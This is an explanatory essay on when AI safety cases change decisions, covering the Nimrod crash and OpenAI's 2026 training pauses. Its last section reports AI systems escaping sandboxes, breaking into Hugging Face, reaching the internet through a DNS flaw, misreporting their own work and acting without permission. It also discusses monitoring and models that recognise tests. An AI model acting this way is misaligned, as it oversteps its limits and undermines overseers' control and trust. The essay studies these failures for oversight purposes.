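# When do AI safety cases change decisions? Independent review, who sets the objectives, and the resources of those who write them

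## What is a safety case, and what has to be true for it to change a decision?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways write them for their regulators, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would write a safety case before a major step, such as a long training run or a public release, and somebody with authority over that step would use it to decide whether to proceed.

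A safety case cannot change a decision by itself. A board can read a bad one and release the system anyway, and a regulator can accept one that nobody has properly checked. Much of the technical writing on safety cases is about how to build the argument. Whether the argument stops, delays or changes anything also depends, perhaps mostly, on the institutions around it: who checks it, who chose the standard it has to meet, whether its writers had the time and data they needed, and what happens when the conclusion is unwelcome.

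### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, is the usual starting point for AI safety cases. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and uses an imaginary language model to show how these parts fit together.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free account can send it requests over the internet. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope also limits how much the model can improve before the developer must write a new case. It allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and from the software that people build around the model, plus some further training.

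A safety case's objectives define what counts as "safe enough". For the imaginary model, the yearly chance that it causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million.

The arguments consist of smaller claims that, if all true, together imply that objective. Here the writers use an inability argument, which is the claim that the model could not do harm on that scale even if it tried. They turn this into a list of red lines, meaning capabilities a system would need to cause such harm, and claim that the model crosses none of them.

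The evidence is whatever supports those claims. The sketch lists a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of a consultation in which experts settled the red lines, the capability tests and their scripts, a report from external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points), and a forecast of how far the model might improve after release.

Nothing on that list measures a chance of one in ten million. Only the argument supports the step from "crosses none of the red lines" to "stays under the threshold", and a reviewer would want to examine that step closely. The main attraction of a safety case is that its writer has to spell this step out, whereas a developer who publishes only test results can leave it unstated. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real system, and they expect early cases to use looser objectives,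 expressed either in words or through stand-ins such as capability thresholds.

A safety case also differs from related documents in its burden of proof and its scope. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so neither reassuring test results nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case alone. A case also concerns one system, whereas the safety frameworks that most large AI developers publish are general policies. They set out which risks the developer tests for, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches them. A developer can build a safety case on its framework, but Buhl and colleagues insist that showing compliance is not enough. The writers must also explain why a system that complies is safe enough, which means defending the thresholds.

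### Who does what

A safety case involves four roles. Someone sets the objective. The producer, usually a team inside the developer, writes the case. A reviewer tests whether the argument and the evidence hold up. A decision-maker then approves, delays or refuses the proposed step.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, draw the process as a loop. In the version in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, the writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also return it. A case can therefore fail at two points, and at both the writer gets reasons and can try again.

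One body can do several of these jobs. For example, a regulator sometimes both reviews the case and rules on it. Regulators typically set the objective where the law requires a safety case, though a developer may be free to choose its own. If the developer does choose, the reviewer should examine that choice too.

An AI company can do all four jobs itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers review the case, that each of them can veto the run, and that the sign-offs include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers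 in charge of the run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it also means that a head of research can be accountable for a run and help judge it. The guidelines cover only training, not use inside the company or release, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from each stage to the next, with an internal advisory group and a board committee overseeing the process.

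A decision-maker who signs off a safety case without understanding it has not really used it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that at least its writers understood the system. They think this is becoming less true because companies are in a hurry and AI tools can now produce coherent text without anyone having understood it. They propose that decision-makers show they understand the system, its safety argument and the decision itself by being able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise in relation to each. Decision-makers should also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. The paper works through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The tests have not yet been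 tried on real decision-makers, so we don't know whether a busy executive would take them or pass them.

### Where the practice came from

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). At that time, heavy industry normally assured safety by following detailed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in this approach, because a company could obey every rule without asking what might go wrong with its own plant. Under a safety case, the company, which knows the plant best, has to answer that question, and the regulator judges the answer.

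The practice spread from there. Regulations made in 1992 required offshore oil and gas operators in Britain to produce safety cases, and railways adopted them too. The Ministry of Defence's standards included a definition that AI researchers still quote, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". But one of the ministry's aircraft, a Nimrod, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 even though it had a safety case. Makers of self-driving cars began using safety cases later.

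AI developers came to safety cases through this literature. In 2024, AISI set out a programme to write "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then. It noted that Anthropic already had the idea in its plans under the name "affirmative cases", and that Google DeepMind's plans included a safety case validated by a red team. AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists the programme's output from December 2024 to June 2025, including a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, a sketch for a model that its developer controls through external measures, and an example on safeguards against misuse. These were exercises, and the institute's researchers wrote that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. In September 2026, OpenAI was still describing safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

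The record of safety cases in older industries offers uncertain reassurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because severe accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics, though most practitioners believe they do. Feakins and colleagues argue that success in other dangerous industries supports using safety cases for AI only if AI developers adopt the methods as well as the name, and they think developers have partly failed to do this. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering choices its makers took throughout its development, and the final tests only confirm them. Much of the AI work, they argue, starts with a finished model. The developer looks for dangerous behaviour, fails to find it, and bases the safety argument on that result.

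### When a case changes a decision

A safety case changes a decision only if some finding it could have produced would have led to a different action. Decision theorists likewise consider any measurement worthless to a decision if no possible result would change that decision.

A safety case affects a release decision only if different findings could have changed that decision. Suppose two AI developers have identical safety cases and both release their models. At the first company, the chief executive had promised customers the model for Monday and would have released it whatever the reviewers wrote. At the second, the safety case did affect the decision, because everyone involved knew that the release would be delayed by a month if the red team broke the safeguards.

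This makes the test hard to apply from outside. A long run of approvals might mean that the systems were safe, that the reviewers never looked, or that nobody listened to the reviewers. Better evidence would be a draft that reviewers sent back with objections, a design that changed after an objection, or a condition that the company wrote down before it knew the results. Even this evidence can mislead, because a company can delay a release for commercial reasons and credit the safety case afterwards.

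How much a safety case can change depends largely on when its producers start work on it. If they start while engineers are still designing the system, they can affect what gets built, for example by identifying a safeguard that the argument will need. If they start once the model is finished, they can still stop or delay its release, or restrict it to fewer users, but it is too late to change the choices made in training. If they start after the company has committed itself to the release, they can only describe a decision already made. People in the older industries call the result "paper safety", meaning documentation that satisfies a procedure but affects nothing. The date on a safety case doesn't always show that it came too late, because a company can commit itself informally weeks before the meeting that approves the release.

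A safety case that comes too late for one decision may still inform a later one. Safety engineers treat the document as something to maintain for as long as the system is in use. AISI's researchers give the example of a team responding to a newly published jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), which goes back to the case written at release to check whether the existing defences are enough. The test therefore has to be applied to a particular decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's review of a Google DeepMind safety case, in which the team's first structured analysis included establishing which decision the case supported.

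### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. What follows is an illustration, and every number in it is invented.

Let p be the chance that a system is unsafe. For a safety case to keep an unsafe system from release, three things have to happen. The objective must cover the danger in question, because a reviewer who checks the case against its objective has no reason to look for anything else; call the share of dangers that it covers c. The review must detect the danger, which it does with chance d if the objective covers it. And the decision-maker must heed the adverse finding, with chance h. The system is stopped or repaired only when all three occur, so the chance of that is c·d·h, and the chance of releasing an unsafe system is

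p(1 − c·d·h).

Take p as 10%, so that without any safety case one system in ten would go out unsafe.

| Situation | c | d | h | Chance of releasing an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong review that nobody heeds | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 10% |
| Strong review, heeded one time in four | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Weak review, always heeded | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 8% |
| Narrow objective, strong review, always heeded | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 8% |
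| All three fairly good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.9% |

If any column is zero, the safety case can't change the decision, however good the rest of it is. Three very different arrangements all come out at 8%. An excellent reviewer, for instance, does no more good than a poor one if the company usually ignores the first and always obeys the second.

Each factor depends on different institutions. Coverage, c, depends on who sets the objective. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people, so a model that regularly caused accidents with fifty deaths each could meet it. Detection, d, requires both an independent reviewer and a producer with enough resources. A reviewer who hopes for another contract from the developer may look less hard, or phrase a serious objection as a suggestion. Even an entirely independent reviewer will miss problems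 if the producers lacked the time to run the tests that would have revealed them. Heeding, h, depends on what follows an adverse finding, which could be a legal bar to going ahead, a veto, some embarrassment, or nothing.

Because the factors multiply, effort reduces risk most when it goes to the weakest one. With a strong review that the company heeds one time in four, the risk is 8%. A perfect reviewer would lower that to 7.5%, while heeding half of the strong reviewer's findings would lower it to 6%. Even if all three factors are about 0.8, the risk only roughly halves, and cutting it to a tenth would require each of them to be above 0.96.

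The model is crude, and its worst simplification is to treat the factors as independent. A reviewer who has seen three warnings ignored may put less work into the fourth. A company that knows it will have to obey its reviewers has a motive to keep the objective narrow, so raising h may lower c. Detection and response can also both depend on the kind of danger. Suppose that half of all dangers are cheap to fix and half are expensive, and that the company acts on 90% of findings about the cheap ones and 10% of findings about the expensive ones. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 20% of the cheap dangers and 80% of the expensive ones. On average, the reviewer detects half of the dangers and the company would act on half of them if told, so with full coverage the formula gives 7.5%. The true figure is 3.9%, because most of the dangers the reviewer finds are the expensive ones, which the company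 rarely acts on.

The chance p is not fixed either. Engineers who expect a thorough review may build more carefully from the start, so a safety case can improve the system before anyone reviews it. The formula leaves out this benefit, which is large if Feakins and colleagues are right about how safety engineering works.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejects everything would score best. Suppose the strong reviewer, who catches 80% of unsafe systems, also objects to 20% of safe ones. If ten out of a hundred systems are unsafe, the reviewer will object to eight of them and to eighteen of the ninety safe ones. More than two-thirds of the objections are then mistaken, and each mistaken one causes a delay or a needless repair. A decision-maker who works this out will start to discount all the objections, including the eight correct ones.

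## How did the Nimrod safety case fail?

BAE Systems, which manufactured the UK's Nimrod aircraft, left much of the analysis for the Nimrod safety case unfinished. QinetiQ, the company that advised the Ministry of Defence on the safety case, approved the work without reading any of the reports, and the ministry's own project team accepted it anyway. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded because of a hazard that the safety case had listed.

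### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was on a routine mission over Helmand province and had recently refuelled in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, the aviation barrister who led the later inquiry, described what happened next in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). A bomb-bay fire warning and a smoke warning came almost together. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure, and within two a crew member reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The crew could not have fought the fire, because it was in a part of the lower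 fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

The source of ignition was the cross-feed duct. According to SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, it carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay beside one of the tanks, and its surface could reach 400 degrees. The danger built up in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added a branch to it in about 1979 and a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source.

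BAE responded to Haddon-Cave's findings by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE was partly right. Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry had to work from photographs and recovered recordings. But the main uncertainty is about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct's role, and accident investigators in Britain and the United States confirmed the board's main conclusions. A good safety case needed only to recognise that fuel could reach a very hot surface in a bay where nobody could put out a fire, even if it couldn't predict which pipe would leak.

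### What BAE Systems left undone

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started in 2001 and continued until 2005. BAE carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

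Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out on 28 October 2009, after an inquiry of nearly two years. Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, severely criticises everyone involved, BAE most of all. He found that BAE had planned the work badly, rushed it and cut corners. When BAE handed over its reports, 40% of the hazards were still "Open", meaning that it had not resolved them, and 30% were "Unclassified", meaning that it had not rated them. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the cross-feed duct, was both Open and Unclassified.

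BAE's engineers had therefore considered the fire that destroyed XV230 enough to give it an entry, but they had not assessed it properly. For many of the open hazards, they wrote only that "further work" was needed.

An unfinished safety case need not be dangerous if the people receiving it know it is unfinished. Haddon-Cave concluded that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. He held three BAE managers primarily responsible and said the episode raised questions about the company's ethical culture. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

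BAE also wrote the safety case without the people who knew the aircraft best. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s, and an engineer who had spent years cleaning them up might have had useful input on H73.

### What QinetiQ did not read

QinetiQ was supposed to check that BAE had rated the risks appropriately and had included evidence that it had reduced them, and to advise the ministry on whether to accept the result. According to the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, QinetiQ never clarified its role, and it sent somebody who had not been properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, where he asked no useful questions. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, contrary to the regulations. The Independent's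 *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reported that QinetiQ's task manager had either signed off the reports himself or approved the signing.

The ministry's project team also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so although QinetiQ was called the independent adviser, nobody clearly had the duty to audit. Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant". As a separate company from BAE, QinetiQ could have objected, but it would have had to read the reports to find problems.

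### What the ministry assumed

Most of those involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that this belief, together with the treatment of the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise, fatally undermined the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a specialist who later advised Britain's Health and Safety Executive on the review, highlights his comparison of the safety case to archaeology. The safety case's writers dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps.

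Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The permanent refuelling system dated only from about 1989, and the RAF began to use the fleet heavily in the late 1990s. The record was much shorter for the combination that probably killed the crew, frequent mid-air refuelling with a hot duct below, and the aircraft were ageing throughout. AI developers face a similar temptation to treat a series of models released without a disaster as evidence that the next one is safe, even though it may differ from the earlier ones in a way that affects safety.

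The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case and supervised him too little. It did not read BAE's reports carefully or follow its own safety plan. In Haddon-Cave's phrase, it "outsourced its thinking". The team had one more chance in the third phase, when it had to rate the risks that BAE had left open, but it rated H73 as "Tolerable".

In November 2004, during this work, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". According to Human Factors 101, nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

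The team was working under heavy pressure, which Haddon-Cave described in a chapter of his report titled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demand for Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept old aircraft flying. George Baber, the RAF officer who led the project team, told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed the tier of airworthiness supervision above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not excuse them.

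### How each failure hid the others

None of these failures would have been enough alone. If BAE had admitted that 40% of the hazards were open, the ministry could hardly have accepted the work that afternoon. QinetiQ could have found the gap by reading the reports, despite what BAE told the meeting, and a careful project manager could have found it without help from BAE or QinetiQ.

Each organisation, though, had reason to think that another had done the checking. After BAE's presentation, there seemed to be nothing left to look for. The ministry could take QinetiQ's signature to mean that an independent expert had examined the reports. Once the ministry had accepted the safety case, everybody else in the RAF had an official document stating that the aircraft was safe.

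Extra reviewers add less protection when they rely on each other. Suppose three people check a document and each has an even chance of spotting a serious gap. If they work separately, all three will miss it one time in eight. If the second and third sign because the first has signed, the gap gets through half the time, even though the document has three signatures. The gap is even more likely to get through if the first person takes less care because two others will be checking.

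In the model of detection and heeding, the Nimrod safety case failed at detection. The ministry never received an adverse finding, so nobody found out whether it would have heeded one.

### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave came to believe that the problem extended well beyond the Nimrod. He blamed a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, a phrase safety engineers now commonly use. In the 2017 speech he listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. He said that consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the documents at great length, partly to justify their fees, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure, but seldom whether the argument was sound. He had called such documents "positively dangerous" because they gave people false confidence.

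Lord Cullen, who investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash, had reported similar problems on the railways in 2001. A former railway inspector told his inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and rarely considered whether the safety case itself was adequate. A senior official at the railway inspectorate said that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". In 2002 the ministry made safety cases compulsory for its aircraft, and it gave the job of writing the Nimrod's to a contractor.

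### What changed afterwards

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations in December 2009, 18 of them only in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon Cave* (2014). The main result was the authority itself, a separate regulator for military flying that began work on 1 April 2010. It followed from Haddon-Cave's principle that the people who set and enforce safety rules should be independent of the people who operate the aircraft. He had found that concern for budgets had previously displaced concern for airworthiness inside the same organisations.

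He also wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and stop outsourcing them to industry. The regulator and the armed services would write and maintain them, with a major role for the crews and engineers who used the equipment. The government rejected his proposal to call them "risk cases".

Good evidence on whether military flying became safer is hard to find. In *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), DE&S, the part of the ministry that buys and supports equipment, credits the review with far-reaching improvements, but it is describing its own reforms. It also acknowledges "significant resource challenges today", which is uncomfortably close to the conditions of 2004. Aerossurance points out that the RAF grounded its Sentry radar aircraft in 2016 because of faulty wiring. This could mean that the new system was willing to stop a fleet from flying, or that it had let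 the wiring deteriorate until it had no choice.

### The dispute over the review

Few people defend the Nimrod safety case. Even Baber told the inquest into the deaths that the hazard assessment contained a mistake, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He said that with hindsight the team would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly. People disagree about when the decline began and whom to blame.

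Haddon-Cave traced the failure to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998 and the years of cuts and reorganisation that followed. The web page *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* disputes this, tracing the failures to a supply policy that the RAF drew up in 1987 and issued in January 1988. It says Haddon-Cave disregarded audits and reports that showed the policy's effects throughout the 1990s. It also argues that Baber should have inherited an up-to-date safety case, and that by commissioning one because his predecessors had not maintained it, he did more to meet his legal obligations than they did. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, objects that Haddon-Cave named officers who served after 1998, gave them no right of reply, and praised those in charge earlier.

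Haddon-Cave's evidence gives the critics some support. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* he quotes a team of RAF inspectors who warned in July 1998 of low staffing, declining experience and too few serviceable aircraft. They said that surveys over the previous two years had found the same problems. The savings targets he blames began in 2000, so they cannot have caused what the inspectors saw. The problems had therefore begun by about 1996. We would need to check the earlier audits to tell whether they go back to 1988.

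An earlier date would make it less fair to single out the two heads of logistics whom Haddon-Cave criticised for the years 1999 to 2004. It would do little to excuse BAE or QinetiQ, since a 1988 supply policy did not prevent QinetiQ from reading the reports.

### What one accident can show

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that people who doubt that safety cases work often cite the Nimrod. The accident shows that having a safety case does not guarantee that anybody has thought about the danger, even when a manufacturer, an adviser and a customer have all agreed to it.

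The Nimrod case cannot tell us how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because it crashed, and a fire that a safety case prevents does not lead to an inquiry. His wider list of faults helps a little, since it covers other military safety cases, but he did not count the good and bad ones. The pattern does appear elsewhere. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose food-safety plan contained untrue statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled. Inspectors missed these too, and an outbreak of illness followed. This failure was also noticed because people were harmed, so the example has the same limitation.

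The accident also cannot show that a better safety case would have saved XV230, though Haddon-Cave was confident of it. A careful writer would very probably have identified the fire risk, since H73 was already on the list. The ministry would then have had to act on it, perhaps by halting air-to-air refuelling or replacing the duct, in the middle of a war and a programme of cuts. It might well have done so once a catastrophic risk was in writing, but this is a guess, because the ministry never faced that choice.

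People also disagree about what a better case would have contained. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, points out that accidents like this one have many sources, including regulation, management, design and maintenance. An argument that covered all of them in full would be too complicated to convince anyone. The report faults the Nimrod case for distracting from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it. Haddon-Cave drew a similar lesson about simplicity but still considered safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. His evidence is much stronger on how this case failed than on how often others succeed.

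## Have safety cases changed decisions at AI companies so far?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, suspended internal work on one model and cancelled the release of another. These are the clearest examples so far of an AI company slowing down for safety reasons. Incidents and test results are enough to explain all four decisions, and no public evidence shows that a safety case caused any of them. OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its training process, so they may have affected later decisions that outsiders can't see.

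### Incidents, failed tests and failed arguments

A company can stop work on a model because of an incident, meaning harm or a near miss. It can also stop because the model does badly on a test, for example by lying about its actions more often than the previous model did. Or it can stop because an argument fails, when the test results look fine but a reviewer shows that they don't support the conclusion. For example, the model may have recognised that it was being tested, or the tests may all have been short although customers will give the model long tasks.

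Companies can respond to incidents and bad test scores without a safety case. A safety case should make the most difference when a decision changes because an argument failed, since an argument can hardly fail unless somebody has written it down. In practice these causes overlap, because a safety case may be the reason a company ran a test or treats a bad score as disqualifying.

| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | Immediate cause | Kind of cause |
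|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training models meant for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Incident |
| Suspension of internal work on Astra, 7 August | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Test result |
| Hold on its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The attack and the test result | Both |
| 11-day stop to training its most capable models, September | A model's escape to the internet | Incident |
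| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse scores than its predecessor on alignment | Failed test |

### The August pauses

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It later restored code execution in a more restricted form and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

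On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

That condition resembles a safety case, since the run could not start until the evidence was good enough. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had used the delay to raise its standards for the safety and security of the training environment. Those measures limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, but they are not evidence that the model behaves well.

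OpenAI suspended work on Astra for a different reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company paused internal activities involving the unreleased model until they met stricter security controls. Internal tests suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety framework. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

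OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra could do everything the Critical level describes, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* noted. It had not shown that Astra could. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 policy for complying with AI laws in California and the European Union, describes acting on this basis as a precaution the company had taken before. This approach sets the same burden of proof as a safety case. In effect, an inability argument had failed, because OpenAI could no longer support the claim that its model was too weak to be dangerous in this way. But this was a judgement about a threshold, and nothing public indicates that anyone had written it up as a safety case.

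The Astra suspension is the best evidence from 2026 that a safety document changed a decision, although the document was a safety framework rather than a safety case. OpenAI had written the rule before it knew the test results. After 7 August, according to Help Net Security, the company extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Some training and evaluation continued because it already met the new standards, but a significant amount of other work had to wait.

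However, the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have applied its rule less strictly otherwise. The company also had to consider its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also that more researchers would have left without a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later concerns.

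### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

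An incident clearly caused this pause, though the August work probably helped OpenAI notice the incident so quickly. When OpenAI replayed records of the July attack through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That result is less impressive than the September alert, because the designers already knew about the July attack when they built the system.

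About a week after the escape, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the training pause, so the cancellation was a separate decision.

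Here a failed test did change a release. The result was unusually easy to recognise because OpenAI had just published the comparison for the previous generation. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A successor that got worse on the same point would have been awkward to release. Still, "no worse than the last model" would be a poor objective for a safety case, because if the last model was unsafe, an equally unsafe successor would pass.

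OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making this decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so it lost only part of its work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation on CNBC as the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He had a point, since an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem. We would learn more from a decision about a model that customers badly wanted but the safety staff did not trust.

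### Safety cases enter the training process

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during the 11-day pause. OpenAI was only then proposing to require structured safety documentation, which suggests that it had not consistently required it before. A safety case is therefore unlikely to have caused the August pauses or the September decision to stop training.

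Under the new guidelines, a safety case can fail. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that after the training team writes its safety case, another staff member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The team must answer the dissent before the case goes to the senior managers who can veto the run. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test, and setting thresholds that block the run. A model that behaves well only when it knows it is being watched could get perfect scores, so reviewers need to know whether it recognised the test to judge what its scores mean.

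Under the guidelines, OpenAI should also immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case. The DNS escape would have counted against the claim that the sandbox contained the model, and training would have stopped under this rule. OpenAI stopped training anyway, so the rule would have added little, but it could matter a great deal in a smaller incident that an executive might be tempted to explain away.

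According to thezvi, fully implementing the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One concern it raises is that the guidelines work by listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody thought of. Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines.

According to IT之家, OpenAI thinks the safety cases it had introduced by 18 November slow its releases but make it more confident that it is proceeding safely. If so, safety cases have already affected the timing of releases. Such a general claim is hard to check, however, without an example of a release that would have gone out earlier.

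OpenAI has also made it easier to carry out a decision to stop. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" that can halt model output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

### Who decides inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

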